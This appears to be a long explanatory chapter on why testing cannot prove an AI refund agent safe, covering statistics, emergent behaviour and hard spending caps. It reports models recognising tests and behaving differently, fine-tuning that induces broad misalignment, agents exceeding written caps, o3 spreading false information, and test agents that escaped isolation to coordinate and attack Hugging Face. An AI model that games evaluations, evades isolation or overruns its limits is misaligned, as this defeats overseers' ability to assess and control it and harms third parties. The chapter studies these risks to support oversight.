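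## How much testing would show that an agent is safe to leave alone?

Suppose the bank and its graders settle what counts as a wrong decision, and the bank gives clerks the cases the graders can't agree on. The bank still needs to know how often the agent gets the other cases wrong. An auditor checks 25 of the agent's decisions and finds no errors.

That result excludes less than one might think. If the agent gets a proportion p of cases wrong, it has a 1 − p chance of getting each case right, and a (1 − p)ⁿ chance of getting n cases right in a row. An agent that is wrong 10% of the time would pass all 25 checks about 7% of the time. To find the highest failure rate that fits a clean record, statisticians usually look for the rate at which such a record would occur only 5% of the time:

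(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

With 25 cases, p is about 11%. For larger samples, a shortcut is the rule of three. When p is small, (1 − p)ⁿ is close to e^(−pn), and e⁻³ is about 0.05, so p is about 3/n. After n clean tests, the bank can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 3/n. This means an agent with a higher failure rate would have produced a clean record less than 5% of the time. It doesn't mean there is a 95% chance that the agent's failure rate is below 3/n, which also depends on how good the bank had reason to think the agent was before testing.

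Because the refund agent handles 10,000 cases a day, even low failure rates add up:

| Clean tests, with no failures | Failure rates excluded | Wrong decisions that could remain |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | Above about 11% | About 1,100 a day |
| 299 | Above 1% | 100 a day |
| 3,000 | Above 0.1% | 10 a day |
| 300,000 | Above 0.001% (1 in 100,000) | One every ten days |

At three minutes a case, grading the 300,000 tests would take one clerk about ten years.

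Each failure during testing increases the number of tests needed. *CORE-RL* (2026) calculates that showing a failure rate below 5% with 90% confidence takes 45 tests if none fail, 77 if one fails and 132 if three fail. For a rate below 1 in 100,000 with 95% confidence, one failure would raise the requirement from 300,000 tests to about 474,000. Running too few tests can also leave the result unclear. In an example from *AgentAssay* (2026), which describes a way to retest agents after a change, 50 trials are too few to establish whether an agent meets an 85% pass mark, so the verdict is "inconclusive".

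How much testing is enough depends on how much damage a failure could do. If the refund agent can lose at most £200 on a wrong payment, losses could still reach £2,000 a day after 3,000 clean tests. A large bank might accept that, and a clerk could grade those tests in about a month. But if one wrong action could wipe out a customer database, even one failure every ten days would be ruinous, and 300,000 clean tests would not rule out that rate.

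Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, reaches a similar conclusion about harmful output from AI models. If a few hundred test prompts produce no harmful output, that is good evidence that the harm occurs less than 1% of the time. But even 100,000 prompts without a harmful output would only halve the odds that the harm occurs about once in 70,000 prompts rather than once in 140,000. Kaur works in a security vendor's research lab, but the arithmetic is easy to check.

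### 275 million miles

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) did the same calculation for driverless cars and found that they would need to travel millions of miles, and possibly billions, to demonstrate their safety. The report, as quoted in *Autonomously Driven Car Kills Pedestrian* (Smith, 2018), considers a target of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, roughly the US rate at the time. Showing with 95% confidence that the cars met this target would take 275 million miles without a death, the figure given by the rule of three. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance. Paddock said in a statement from RAND, which published the report, that no developer had yet logged more than about 1.3 million miles (Fortune, 2016).

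Showing that the cars were better than human drivers would take even longer. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) cites a RAND estimate of five billion miles to show a 20% improvement, but criticises it for using a normal distribution, which is inaccurate when there are few crashes. That criticism doesn't affect the 275 million figure, which comes from the formula for a run without failures.

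Five million miles without a collision like the Cruise one would rule out only rates above about one in 1.7 million miles. Cruise later estimated that such collisions were rarer than that, so its driving could not have ruled out the hazard.

Software agents are easier to test than cars in one respect, because a bank can run thousands of copies at once on simulated complaints. It could get through 300,000 cases in days or hours. Writing realistic complaints and deciding what the agent should have done with each takes longer. A program can check whether the agent refunded the right amount for a duplicate fee, but a person has to judge how it handled the bereaved daughter's complaint.

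### A million combinations

Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers would need new ways to test driverless cars, and that regulation would have to adapt. The refund agent requires both changes too, partly because the number of possible situations grows so quickly. Suppose a complaint varies in ten ways, such as the type of fee, the amount, the delay and the customer's circumstances, and each has four possible values. That makes 4¹⁰, or 1,048,576, combinations. The agent would need 105 days at its normal pace to handle each combination once, and real letters vary in far more than ten ways.

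Combinatorial testing reduces the number of tests needed by covering every combination of values for a few factors at a time, instead of for all the factors at once. Ten factors with four values each have 720 pairs of values. Each test covers 45 of them, so a few dozen well-chosen tests can cover them all. This works well when a fault depends on one or two factors, as faults in ordinary software often do.

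The daughter's complaint depended on three factors: her mother had died, the claim was late, and the delay had a good reason. Any three factors have 64 combinations, so 30 tests would miss more than half of them. The bank could cover every combination of any three factors with a few hundred tests at most, but the next difficult complaint might depend on four.

Language models can also make different decisions when the same facts are worded differently. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents five rewordings of each task with the same meaning. Many models remained sensitive to the wording, though the newest ones were generally somewhat better. Passing one test is therefore weaker evidence that an agent will handle the same combination of facts correctly again than it would be for a fixed program.

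A tester can also overlook whole types of failure. *Who Tests the Testers?* (2026) sorts failures in agents' tool calls along three dimensions, including how the failure happens and where in the agent's work it occurs, then looks for types missing from existing tests. It counts a test as new only if existing tests lack its value on at least one dimension. A new combination of familiar values, such as the daughter's complaint, would therefore not count.

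Another approach is adversarial search, in which people or AI systems look for cases that make the agent fail and use each result to choose what to try next. Any failure they find gives the bank something to fix. A search that finds none is useful evidence of safety only if it would probably have found failures in an unsafe agent and none in a safe one.

In a hypothetical example from Kaur, a search would find a failure in 90% of unsafe agents and 10% of acceptable ones. If it finds nothing, the odds that the agent is unsafe fall by a factor of nine. Ordinary testing would need about 4,400 clean prompts to provide as much evidence about a harm that occurs once in 1,000 prompts. But if the search would find a failure in 90% of both kinds of agent, its result doesn't help the bank tell which kind it has. Kaur considers it an open question how well adaptive search works for rare harms. The search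 also doesn't show how often real customers would trigger the failures it finds.

A bank could also try to forecast rare failures from more common ones. Suppose a fraudulent refund goes through only if an intake agent invents an approval, the refund agent doesn't look it up, and a checking agent misses the mistake. The bank could use a few thousand tests to estimate how often each failure happens. If each happens once in 50 cases, the forecast is one bad refund in 125,000. But if the same misleading letter fools all three agents, the true rate could be close to one in 50.

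Another method is to run each test complaint many times, find the complaints that the agent fails most often, and estimate how much higher the worst failure rate would be in a larger set. This works only if the untested complaints resemble the tested ones. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026), which studies statistical limits on the risk from agents' multi-step tasks, warns that such limits depend on assumptions that audits do not test. Different assumptions can produce substantially different results. Forecasting seems useful for deciding where to look for failures, but it is a weak basis for leaving an agent alone.

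### Succeeding every time

An agent that is right 90% of the time has a 43% chance of being right on eight randomly chosen cases in a row (0.9⁸). If it instead repeats a single randomly chosen case eight times, its chance of being right every time is between 43% and 90%. The chance is 43% if the agent is equally likely to fail on every case, and 90% if it always succeeds on nine-tenths of cases and always fails on the rest. A bank would much prefer the second kind of agent, because the bank could learn which cases to send to clerks. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) therefore recommends measuring repeated success on each task before averaging across tasks.

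In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) tested AI models on 507 simulated business tasks, including refunds, booking changes and insurance claims. Each model attempted every task 20 times, and software checked whether the model had made the right changes to the database and no others.

| Model | Average success on one attempt | Tasks with 20 successes out of 20 |
|---|---|---|
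| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 47.5% |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 17.6% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7% | 10.9% |

If Claude Opus 5 had been equally likely to succeed on every task, it would have succeeded 20 times on only about 0.03% of them. Its failures were therefore heavily concentrated in certain tasks. Qwen3.8-27B was much less consistent, succeeding at least once on 89% of the tasks but every time on only 11%.

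A bank might miss many of these failures if it read only the conversation. Most began with a tool error or a failed lookup that the agent didn't recover from, and some agents carried on as if the action had worked. Many failed attempts also ended normally after valid changes to the records.

Rabanser and colleagues studied whether the reliability of AI agents has kept up with their capability. They tested 15 models released from early 2024 to mid-2026 on general research tasks and simulated airline customer service. They ran each model five times on each task, and also introduced tool faults and changes in data formats. Their overall reliability score combines consistency, robustness to these faults and changes, and how well an agent's stated confidence matches its results.

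Over those two years, the models became much more accurate, but their reliability improved only moderately on customer service and barely on the research tasks. Outcomes often varied between attempts, even with randomness set to zero on models that allowed it. The models' stated confidence became more realistic, and newer models broke fewer rules. Incorrect charges and refunds remained the most common violation.

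The number of models makes this evidence look stronger than it is. The customer service test had only 26 tasks because earlier researchers had found errors in the other 24. The newest models in the study, such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, came before Claude Opus 5, so the study can't show whether reliability has improved since. But even Claude Opus 5 failed at least once on more than half of Li, Ko and colleagues' tasks.

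Rerunning a task also doesn't help when the agent keeps failing in the same way. Some analytical tasks in *DMAIC-Bench* (2026) required the agent to change course instead of continuing or stopping. On those tasks, 11 of 13 agents never got all three attempts right.

### Do the tests count as separate evidence?

The rule of three assumes that the tests are independent and that they represent the cases the agent will meet. Repeated runs of the same case easily break the first assumption. Suppose the bank tests 1,000 sample complaints 300 times each and sees no failures. The 300,000 results cover only 1,000 situations, so the agent could still fail every time on up to 0.3% of new situations, or 30 cases a day.

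Milletarì and Kundu simulated 20 tasks with 20 attempts each, giving 400 results and an average success rate of 48%. Treating the results as independent gives a standard error (the typical size of the sampling error) of 2.5 percentage points, but treating them as repeated attempts at 20 tasks gives 7.3 points. The 400 results were therefore about as informative as 47 independent ones. More attempts would have given a more precise success rate for those 20 tasks, but little information about other tasks.

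AI developers' published results can have the same problem. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examined reports of zero or near-zero failures. An OpenAI result came from repeated runs of one task, and an Anthropic result counted tasks that the model could attempt up to 30 times, so neither number can go directly into the 3/n formula.

Tests also need to resemble real use. On Li, Ko and colleagues' tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded 68.6% of the time in retail but only 8.3% in car insurance. A bank that tested its agent mostly on duplicate fees could be just as wrong about how well it handles disputed standing orders. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) recommends estimating how often each condition occurs in real use and generating tests to match, because existing test cases often have a different mix of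 conditions.

The bank could get a more realistic mix of complaints by running the agent alongside its clerks for a month. The agent would decide each live complaint, but only the clerks' decisions would take effect. The bank would forgo a month of savings from the agent, and it wouldn't learn how customers would respond to the agent's questions. The test would also cover only that month's complaints, so it might miss complaints about a fee charged every December.

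### When the agent recognises the test

Even a realistic set of complaints may not show how the agent behaves at work, because the model may be able to tell a test from real use, an ability called evaluation awareness. It might recognise a test from an obviously invented name, a tidy account history or a question that no customer would ask. It might then follow the rules more carefully than usual, or break them because it infers that the refunds aren't real.

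Models are often good at telling tests from real conversations. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) summarise work from 2025 in which some models sometimes wrote during safety tests that they were probably being tested. They also ran their own experiment, showing 12 models a mix of test and real conversations and asking which were which. Given one of each, the models would typically rank the test as more test-like about 76% to 89% of the time. The newest model in each of the three commercial families did best.

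The experiment measured whether models can recognise a test when asked. It did not measure whether they do so unprompted or behave differently as a result. Evidence on whether test awareness affects behaviour is mixed. When other researchers altered the internal signals linked to test awareness, models' safety-related behaviour changed. But *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites one study in which the awareness models expressed in writing had little effect on their behaviour. In another, only five of 25 models differed by more than 1% in their compliance with requests depending on whether they inferred that someone was observing them.

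A difference of 1% is small for most purposes, but it is 1,000 times the failure rate that the bank would be trying to establish with 300,000 tests. More tests of the same kind wouldn't help, because an agent that behaves well whenever it recognises a test would pass all of them.

This has already affected some safety assessments. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside evaluator that declined to issue an assessment of a leading model because the model mentioned being tested so often that the results weren't reliable. Testing on live complaints is probably the bank's best protection, since the agent would have few clues that its decisions weren't taking effect. The bank should still check that the software doesn't give it any clues, such as a payment tool with "test" in its name.

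### How long does a result last?

A test result applies to a particular combination of model, instructions, tools and surrounding software. If the bank changes any of these, the failure rate may change too. Even an upgrade can make an agent worse. In the experiments with performance targets, some newer models did worse than older ones. A supplier may also update a model without the bank's knowledge.

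The cases an agent receives can change even without a new version of the agent. Once customers start copying a complaint template, for example, last month's complaints no longer represent the ones the agent receives. Rabanser and colleagues therefore recommend repeating tests over time, as databases move and data formats change. They would also require more reliability from an agent that acts alone than from one whose work a person checks. A framework for managing agents' risks throughout their use, with continuous monitoring, ranked tenth in importance and fourth in cost-effectiveness in Gekker and colleagues' survey of experts.

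At 10,000 cases a day, the bank needs 30 days to collect 300,000 real complaints. If it changes the handbook every fortnight, it will never finish testing one version before it introduces the next. It could use simulated complaints instead, but then it has to assume that they resemble real ones and that the agent doesn't recognise them as tests.

Earlier results can still be useful after a change. A new apology in the agent's letters is unlikely to affect how it adds up fees, so the bank could rerun a modest set of old cases and concentrate on testing the letters. A new model could affect everything, so the bank would want to compare the old and new versions, but small changes in the failure rate are hard to detect. To have an 80% chance of noticing that the rate had doubled from 1% to 2%, the bank would need about 1,800 separate cases for each version. To have the same chance of noticing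 a rise from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 50,000, it would need about 1.9 million cases for each.

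## What is emergent behaviour, and why do risk assessments miss it?

Emergent behaviour is behaviour that nobody specified and that tests of the separate parts miss. A bank usually tests one agent on one complaint at a time. The refund agent could pass 300,000 such tests and still behave in ways the bank did not expect once 1,000 copies of it have spent a month reading saved notes and passing cases to other agents. Emergent behaviour can come from training, long operation or interaction between agents, so a bank would have to look for it in the model, in the notes and files the agent has built up, and in the whole system as it runs.

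### What a model picks up in training

Developers often adapt a general-purpose model to a job by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples. This adjusts the model's internal numbers until its output resembles the examples. The model uses the same numbers to answer questions on every other subject, so a narrow set of examples can affect its behaviour well beyond the subject they cover. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) studies a harmful form of this, in which narrow fine-tuning makes a model behave badly across a broad but uneven range of questions.

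*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) fine-tuned Llama-3.3-70B, an openly available model from Meta, on risky financial data, which is close to a bank's business. Practically none of the model's test answers counted as misaligned before the fine-tuning, but 40.7% did afterwards. Its score on a separate honesty test fell from 56.3% to 46.2%. Betley and colleagues had already found that training on insecure code could cause bad behaviour on unrelated tasks.

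These researchers were trying to produce the effect, so their figures don't show how often ordinary fine-tuning causes it. But a bank could miss it. Suppose the bank fine-tunes the refund agent on 5,000 old letters, some from a period when clerks brushed off valid complaints. Testers would check how the agent now writes about refunds. They would have less reason to check what it does when a customer mentions a suspicious payment, because none of the letters dealt with one.

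A partial repair can also be misleading. The researchers tried to correct the fine-tuned Llama by adjusting its internal signals while it ran. Depending on the method, its honesty score rose to between 74.6% and 79.4%, well above where it had started, but 20.8% to 24.2% of its answers were still misaligned. Someone who tracked only honesty would have thought the model was better than the original.

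Some of this may become predictable. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues found that a model's internal activity before fine-tuning could help predict how well aligned its answers to particular questions would be afterwards, though a bank that rents its model usually can't see this activity. Prevention looks harder. The same team varied the training schedule but found no strong case of a model that learned the narrow material equally well and stayed better aligned in general.

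### Drift during long operation

Some agents save notes for later cases, so their own output becomes part of their input. Suppose the refund agent refuses a customer who claims that a letter never arrived, and saves the note "missing-letter claims are usually false". It reads the note in the next similar case, refuses again, and saves the refusal as another example. After a month it is applying a rule that isn't in any handbook, although the bank hasn't changed the model, the instructions or the tools. A test that starts every case with an empty memory would not reveal the rule.

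Even without saved notes, an agent working on a long case can lose track of important facts or of the task itself as the text it has to take in grows, according to Reid and colleagues. They cite work by Yang and colleagues on agents that handle confidential information, in which models became substantially worse at withholding it over long interactions. A test with a single exchange therefore probably understates the risk.

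Several agents can also drift together, as happened with the contact list that o3 invented in the AI Village. Each agent adapted to what it found in the shared files, and the agents' stored memories kept the false belief going. One agent tried to rebuild the missing list from its own mailbox. Reid and colleagues estimate that the episode took up more than eight hours of every agent's time. The people running the Village eventually banned o3 after it had repeatedly spread false information for months.

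The Village had no comparison group, so nobody can say how much the shared files contributed or how long the belief would have lasted without them. There is little controlled evidence on this point. Existing benchmarks measure how easily an agent switches to a wrong answer when others press it, but not how strongly it then resists correction.

### Interaction between agents

Agents can produce a bad result together without any of them making a mistake. Suppose two banks each let an agent set the fee for sending money abroad, and their customers make 20,000 transfers a week in total. If both agents charge £10, the banks split the transfers evenly and each takes £100,000 a week. If one agent cuts its fee to £8 and wins 15,000 of the transfers, its bank takes £120,000 that week. The other agent then matches the cut, and each bank takes £80,000 a week from then on.

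The bank that cuts its fee earns an extra £20,000 once, then loses £20,000 every week afterwards, so it is worse off by the third week. An agent told to maximise profit over a year would do better to leave the fee at £10, and so would its rival. Customers would then pay £40,000 a week more than at the lower fee, even though the agents never exchanged a message. Economists call this tacit collusion. A tester who examined either agent alone would miss it, because each agent's pricing looks sensible on its own.

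Inside one organisation, trouble more often starts with a mistake. Reid and colleagues call it a cascading reliability failure when one agent passes on an error and the next accepts it as valid. Suppose an intake agent summarises "nobody told me about the fee" as "customer was told about the fee". The refund agent then refuses a refund, a third agent writes a confident letter, and a fourth records that the bank has explained its charges. When the customer complains again, her case opens with that record, and the error is now treated as fact. No agent after the first did anything unusual with the information it had.

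False consensus is a related failure in which agents agree on a wrong answer and reinforce one another. A bank might have three agents vote on each large refund, expecting the majority to be more reliable than any one agent. If each agent is wrong 10% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is wrong only 2.8% of the time (3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³). But if the same letters mislead all three, the majority is wrong 10% of the time and the extra votes don't help. Discussion before the vote can increase errors because models tend to conform. Zhu and colleagues, whom Reid and colleagues cite, found that an agent's confidence in its first answer was strongly related to whether it later conformed.

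*Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes both failures in case studies where teams of agents had to estimate probabilities. In a team whose members criticised each other's forecasts, pressure to agree suppressed a correct minority view. In a team that worked in sequence, the later agents committed to a confident probability without checking whether the earlier ones had found any real evidence. A third team, which had to reach a consensus, settled near the midpoint of its members' views. These are single cases, so they illustrate the mechanisms but don't show how common those mechanisms are.

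Cemri, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2025) used 1,642 records of runs from seven frameworks for building teams of agents to sort failures into 14 types. About 44.2% of the failures were problems of system design, such as poorly specified tasks and roles. Another 32.3% were misalignment between agents, which includes withholding information, wandering off the task and failing to ask for clarification. The remaining 23.5% were failures to check the work properly. A language model labelled the records. The percentages are shares of failures, so they don't show how often such systems fail.

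A single label can also oversimplify a failure. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), which studied only discussions that ended in a wrong answer, allows several labels for each failure because causes can interact. Several causes also combined in the example of the miswritten summary: the intake agent misread the letter, the refund agent saw only the summary, and nobody compared the final letter with the original complaint.

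### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing in internal cybersecurity evaluations of several models attacked Hugging Face, the platform for sharing AI models. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an unreleased research model comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol was mainly responsible, and the models were running under reduced safeguards.

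OpenAI had meant the agents to work in isolation. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board that OpenAI had not approved, and that about 700 of them eventually took part in the attack. Two METR staff members and a contractor from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, carried out the investigation, and its main figures appear in Mint's *AI agents going 'rogue' should prompt the world to think*.

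Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face* dates the attack to the weekend of 11 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI contacted the company the same day, but did not yet know that the agents were its own. It realised this on 20 July, according to the timeline that software developer Simon Willison reproduces in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, and publicly named its models on 21 July.

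OpenAI's technical report traces the behaviour back to May, more than two months before the attack, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May*. That date comes from OpenAI's own account. OpenAI had asked METR and Redwood to look only at 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

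It would be hard to attribute the incident to training, long operation or interaction alone. Whatever its cause, a conventional assessment would probably have missed it, because an assessor who knew that the agents ran in isolation would have marked "agents coordinate with each other" as not applicable and assessed the risks of one agent working by itself.

### Are these ordinary design faults?

Many failures that people call emergent look like bad design. Cemri, Pan and colleagues counted more failures from design problems than from any other category, and redesigning the systems improved success by 9.4 percentage points in one case and 15.6 in another. Reid and colleagues report that GitHub's engineers blamed unreliable handoffs between agents on "missing structure, not model capability". *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* suggests that developers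 could use a team of agents' specification alone to predict which kinds of failure the team is prone to, at least at the coarse level tested in the paper's experiment.

Even the Hugging Face incident has an explanation of this sort. Ben Bernstein, who manages a team of advisers at the security firm Huntress, argues that researchers triggered it by giving the models roughly 200 impossible test tasks (TechCentral.ie's *Hundreds of agents went rogue in lead up to Hugging Face breach*).

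The objection is right about many cases, and a bank should fix its vague handoffs first. But the objection explains less than it seems to. Many of the failures remained after redesign. A bank that knows a team of agents is prone to false consensus still can't tell which refunds the team will get wrong, or how many. The impossible tasks explain why the agents couldn't succeed honestly, but someone who sets an impossible test would normally expect a lot of failed tests, not an attack by 700 agents on another company. OpenAI concluded that the incident was as much a failure of alignment as of security.

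A risk assessor has to list a design fault in advance, so it matters little to the assessment whether an expert can find it afterwards.

### One row for each risk

A risk and control self-assessment usually produces a risk register, a table with a row for each risk that scores its likelihood and cost and lists its controls. The refunds desk might have one row for an intake agent that misreads a letter, another for a refund agent that fails to look up an approval, and a third for a checking agent that misses a mistake. The manager could reasonably score all three as minor, because in each case the other two agents provide some protection. But the register has no row for the confusing letter that makes all three agents fail at once, and adding up the scores wouldn't reveal that risk.

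More careful methods keep much the same structure. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar, 2026) divides AI risk into 70 subcategories and grades each from A to E. A whole category's grade is its worst result, adjusted for how widespread the concerns are. This is better than averaging, which would have hidden how bad the worst case was in the paper's worked example. There, an old version of GPT-4 disclosed private email addresses in 0% of trials at first, 51% after seeing one example of such a disclosure and 84% after seeing three. But the adjustment reflects how many risks are serious, not whether one sets off another.

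Their method also leaves a visible gap wherever they know how a risk could arise but have no test for it. Ordinary risk registers could usefully copy this, but the method can't mark a gap for behaviour that nobody has thought of. A longer list of risks is unlikely to solve that problem, since there are already at least 74 AI risk taxonomies, according to Galdon Clavell and colleagues, who work for an auditing firm.

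Regulators make a similar assumption when they hold a firm responsible for its risks. Reed and colleagues explain that regulation expects the firm's staff to foresee what could go wrong and put controls in place. With AI, part of the necessary knowledge sits with the companies that built or adapted the model, and they may keep it to themselves for commercial reasons. Some risks come from the way the suppliers' technologies interact and don't appear until the firm starts using the finished system, so no supplier could have warned the firm about them. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) argues that in engineering, too, checking the components can't replace checking the whole system.

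### A thousand copies

The register's most expensive omission may be the number of agents that fail together. Suppose the bank splits its 10,000 daily complaints evenly among 1,000 copies of the refund agent. A copy that fails pays £200 on each of its ten daily cases for five days before anyone notices, which costs £10,000. Each copy has a 1% chance of failing in a given year.

On average, ten copies fail each year and the bank loses £100,000, and a register would probably record those figures. But the average is the same whether the copies fail separately, each because of an unlucky combination in its own cases, or together, because of one flaw they all share.

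| | Copies fail separately | One flaw hits every copy |
|---|---|---|
| Average failures a year | 10 | 10 |
| Chance of a year with no failures | 0.004% | 99% |
| Chance of more than 30 failures | Less than 1 in 10 million | 1% |
| Failures to plan for, to be covered in 99.9% of years | 21 | 1,000 |
| Money needed for that | £210,000 | £10 million |

If the copies fail separately, the number of failures has a standard deviation (a measure of how far it typically strays from the average) of √(1,000 × 0.01 × 0.99), or about 3.1. If they fail together, the standard deviation is 1,000 × √(0.01 × 0.99), or about 99.5. With the same number of agents and the same individual failure rate, the bank needs almost 50 times as much money in reserve when the copies fail together.

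Past losses are little help in telling these situations apart. If the copies fail separately, ten years of records will contain about 100 failures, and the average recorded loss will be close to the true average. If they share a flaw, there is a 90% chance (0.99¹⁰) that the ten years contain no failures. The Basel formula would then multiply an average loss of zero by 15. If the flaw is triggered once in those ten years, the recorded average is £1 million a year, ten times the true figure.

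A mixture of independent and shared risk is more realistic, and in one way more deceptive. Suppose nine-tenths of each copy's 1% risk is independent of the other copies and one-tenth comes from a flaw they all share. In a normal year about nine copies fail. After ten years the bank has a record of about 90 failures, which looks like plenty of evidence, but there is a 99% chance that the shared flaw caused none of them. Each year the flaw still has a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing a £10 million loss.

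The shared flaw could be as ordinary as a misprint in the handbook or a supplier's update that changes how the model reads dates. The arithmetic is simplified, because real copies receive different complaints and a shared flaw might affect only some of them. The 1% is also made up. A real bank would have little basis for choosing between 1% and 0.1% for a flaw that has never appeared, yet its reserves would depend heavily on the choice.

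### How insurers have responded

Insurance works well when losses are independent. If 1,000 firms each insure one agent for £10,000, and each agent is equally likely to fail, an insurer that charges each firm £250 can pay for 25 failures and will almost never need to pay for more. If all the agents run on one model with one flaw, they could all fail at once, and the insurer would have to charge each firm the full £10,000 to be sure it could pay.

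Insurers are aware of this. PYMNTS's *Is the Enterprise Insurance Market Agentic AI's Hidden Ceiling?* describes it as accumulation risk, because one failure in a shared model could lead to thousands of claims from otherwise unrelated companies. Kevin Kalinich of the broker Aon has said that insurers could absorb a $400 million or $500 million loss at a single company, but he worries about "systemic, correlated, aggregated risk", as quoted in aicentral's *The coverage gap*.

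According to aicentral, AIG, WR Berkley and Great American have each asked US state regulators for approval to exclude AI claims from the ordinary liability cover they sell to companies. WR Berkley's proposed wording would exclude claims over "any actual or alleged use" of AI. AIG said it had no plans to apply its own exclusions immediately. Verisk, which writes standard policy language for most US commercial insurers, has published forms that let them exclude generative AI.

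Other insurers see a market in covering AI. Newsmax's *Who Covers AI Business Blunders?* (2026) reports that Armilla, a specialist insurer, tests AI models before covering them and turns down anything to do with medical diagnosis or mental health. Munich Re covers both companies that design models and those that use them. Deloitte projects that AI insurance premiums could reach $4.8 billion a year by 2032, about a third of the value of the whole cyber insurance market in 2025.

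Shared flaws are one reason for insurers' caution. Another is that they have few past claims, which makes the risk hard to price, according to Reuters' *As AI agents go rogue, cyber insurers are adapting their policies*. MSIG, QBE and Beazley are among those reviewing their policy wording, partly because most cyber policies assume a security event such as a break-in or stolen data. But an agent can cause a loss using access the company deliberately gave it.

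Many companies may not realise how this affects them. Erin Kenneally, whose firm sells insurers evidence about AI risk and so benefits from their worries, argues that insurers are removing AI from policies faster than they are adding it (Hinton (2026), in *AI Exclusions Are Spreading. Most Companies Don't Know They've Lost Cover*). If the bank's 1,000 refund agents made the same mistake, every payment would come from an authorised system, with no intruder involved. The cyber insurer might say that nobody had attacked the bank, and the liability insurer might say that its policy no longer covered AI.

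## Which controls still work when behaviour cannot be predicted?

Even if a bank cannot predict or insure against a shared failure among its refund agents, it can still limit how much money it would lose. Stockbrokers have faced this problem for years, because their trading software can send thousands of orders before anyone notices a mistake.

### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

Knight Capital was an American broker that accounted for about a tenth of trading in US-listed shares. On 1 August 2012 it lost more than $460 million because of a fault in its router, the software that splits customers' orders into smaller ones and sends them to exchanges. The US Securities and Exchange Commission's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces the fault back to 2003.

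In 2003, Knight stopped using a feature called Power Peg but left its code on the servers. Two years later, Knight moved the function that stopped Power Peg once an order was complete, and did not test whether Power Peg still worked. In July 2012, it wrote new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme due to start on 1 August. Knight intended this code to replace Power Peg, and reused the switch that had once turned Power Peg on.

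Knight installed the new code in stages over several days, but a technician missed one of the eight servers. Nobody checked the work, and no written procedure required a check. From about 8 a.m. on 1 August, an internal system sent staff 97 emails containing the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them.

When the market opened at 9:30, seven servers worked correctly. The eighth ran Power Peg, which kept sending orders for customers whose orders were already complete. Staff tried to fix this by removing the new code from the seven healthy servers, which made them run Power Peg too. In 45 minutes the router sent more than four million orders while trying to fill 212 customer orders (SEC, 2013). Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it hadn't meant to buy, and had sold short about $3.15 billion of others.

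A $2 million limit on the account where Knight's unwanted positions piled up might have contained the loss, but no software enforced it. Senior staff could see the positions growing on a monitoring screen, but the screen didn't show the limits, sent no automatic alerts and fell behind when trading was heavy. Knight lost about 7% of the $6.65 billion it had accumulated. At the same rate, a $2 million position would have lost about $140,000.

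### A limit on the total

US brokers were already legally required to enforce such limits. The SEC had adopted its market access rule in November 2010, and it was fully in force by the end of November 2011. The rule is meant to limit a broker's financial exposure systematically, according to the Federal Register's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010).

The Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 240.15c3–5* (2011) requires a broker to set thresholds in advance for each customer and for the whole firm, and to have systems that reject any order that would exceed them. The systems must also reject orders that look like duplicates or have an unreasonable price or size. The broker must keep direct and exclusive control of its financial limits and review its controls at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify them. Knight was the first firm the SEC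 penalised under the rule, and paid $12 million.

The same idea works for refunds. Even if each payment is limited to £200, a fault can make the refund agent issue a very large number of them. At 10,000 cases a day, the bank could lose up to £2 million. If the bank's payment system also adds up the day's refunds and rejects any that would take the total above £50,000, the bank can pay out no more than that in a day. Because this check depends only on the total, it works even if nobody foresaw the cause, whether the agent has misread the handbook, the supplier has changed the model or a fraudster has written a persuasive letter.

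The cap is a hard limit, meaning software outside the AI model enforces it whatever the model does. A written cap offers much less protection, and agents in the *EAIR* simulations usually exceeded their written caps.

A hard cap also limits the damage from a common-cause failure. If the bank had capped all 1,000 copies at a combined £50,000 a day, their shared flaw would have cost at most £250,000 over five days instead of £10 million.

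To enforce the cap, the bank's payment system has to reserve the money for each payment before approving it. Suppose the day's total stands at £49,800 when all 1,000 copies ask to pay £200 at once. If each check counts only completed payments, every request appears to fit under the cap, and the total jumps to £249,800. Knight had a similar gap, because some of its limits did not count outstanding orders.

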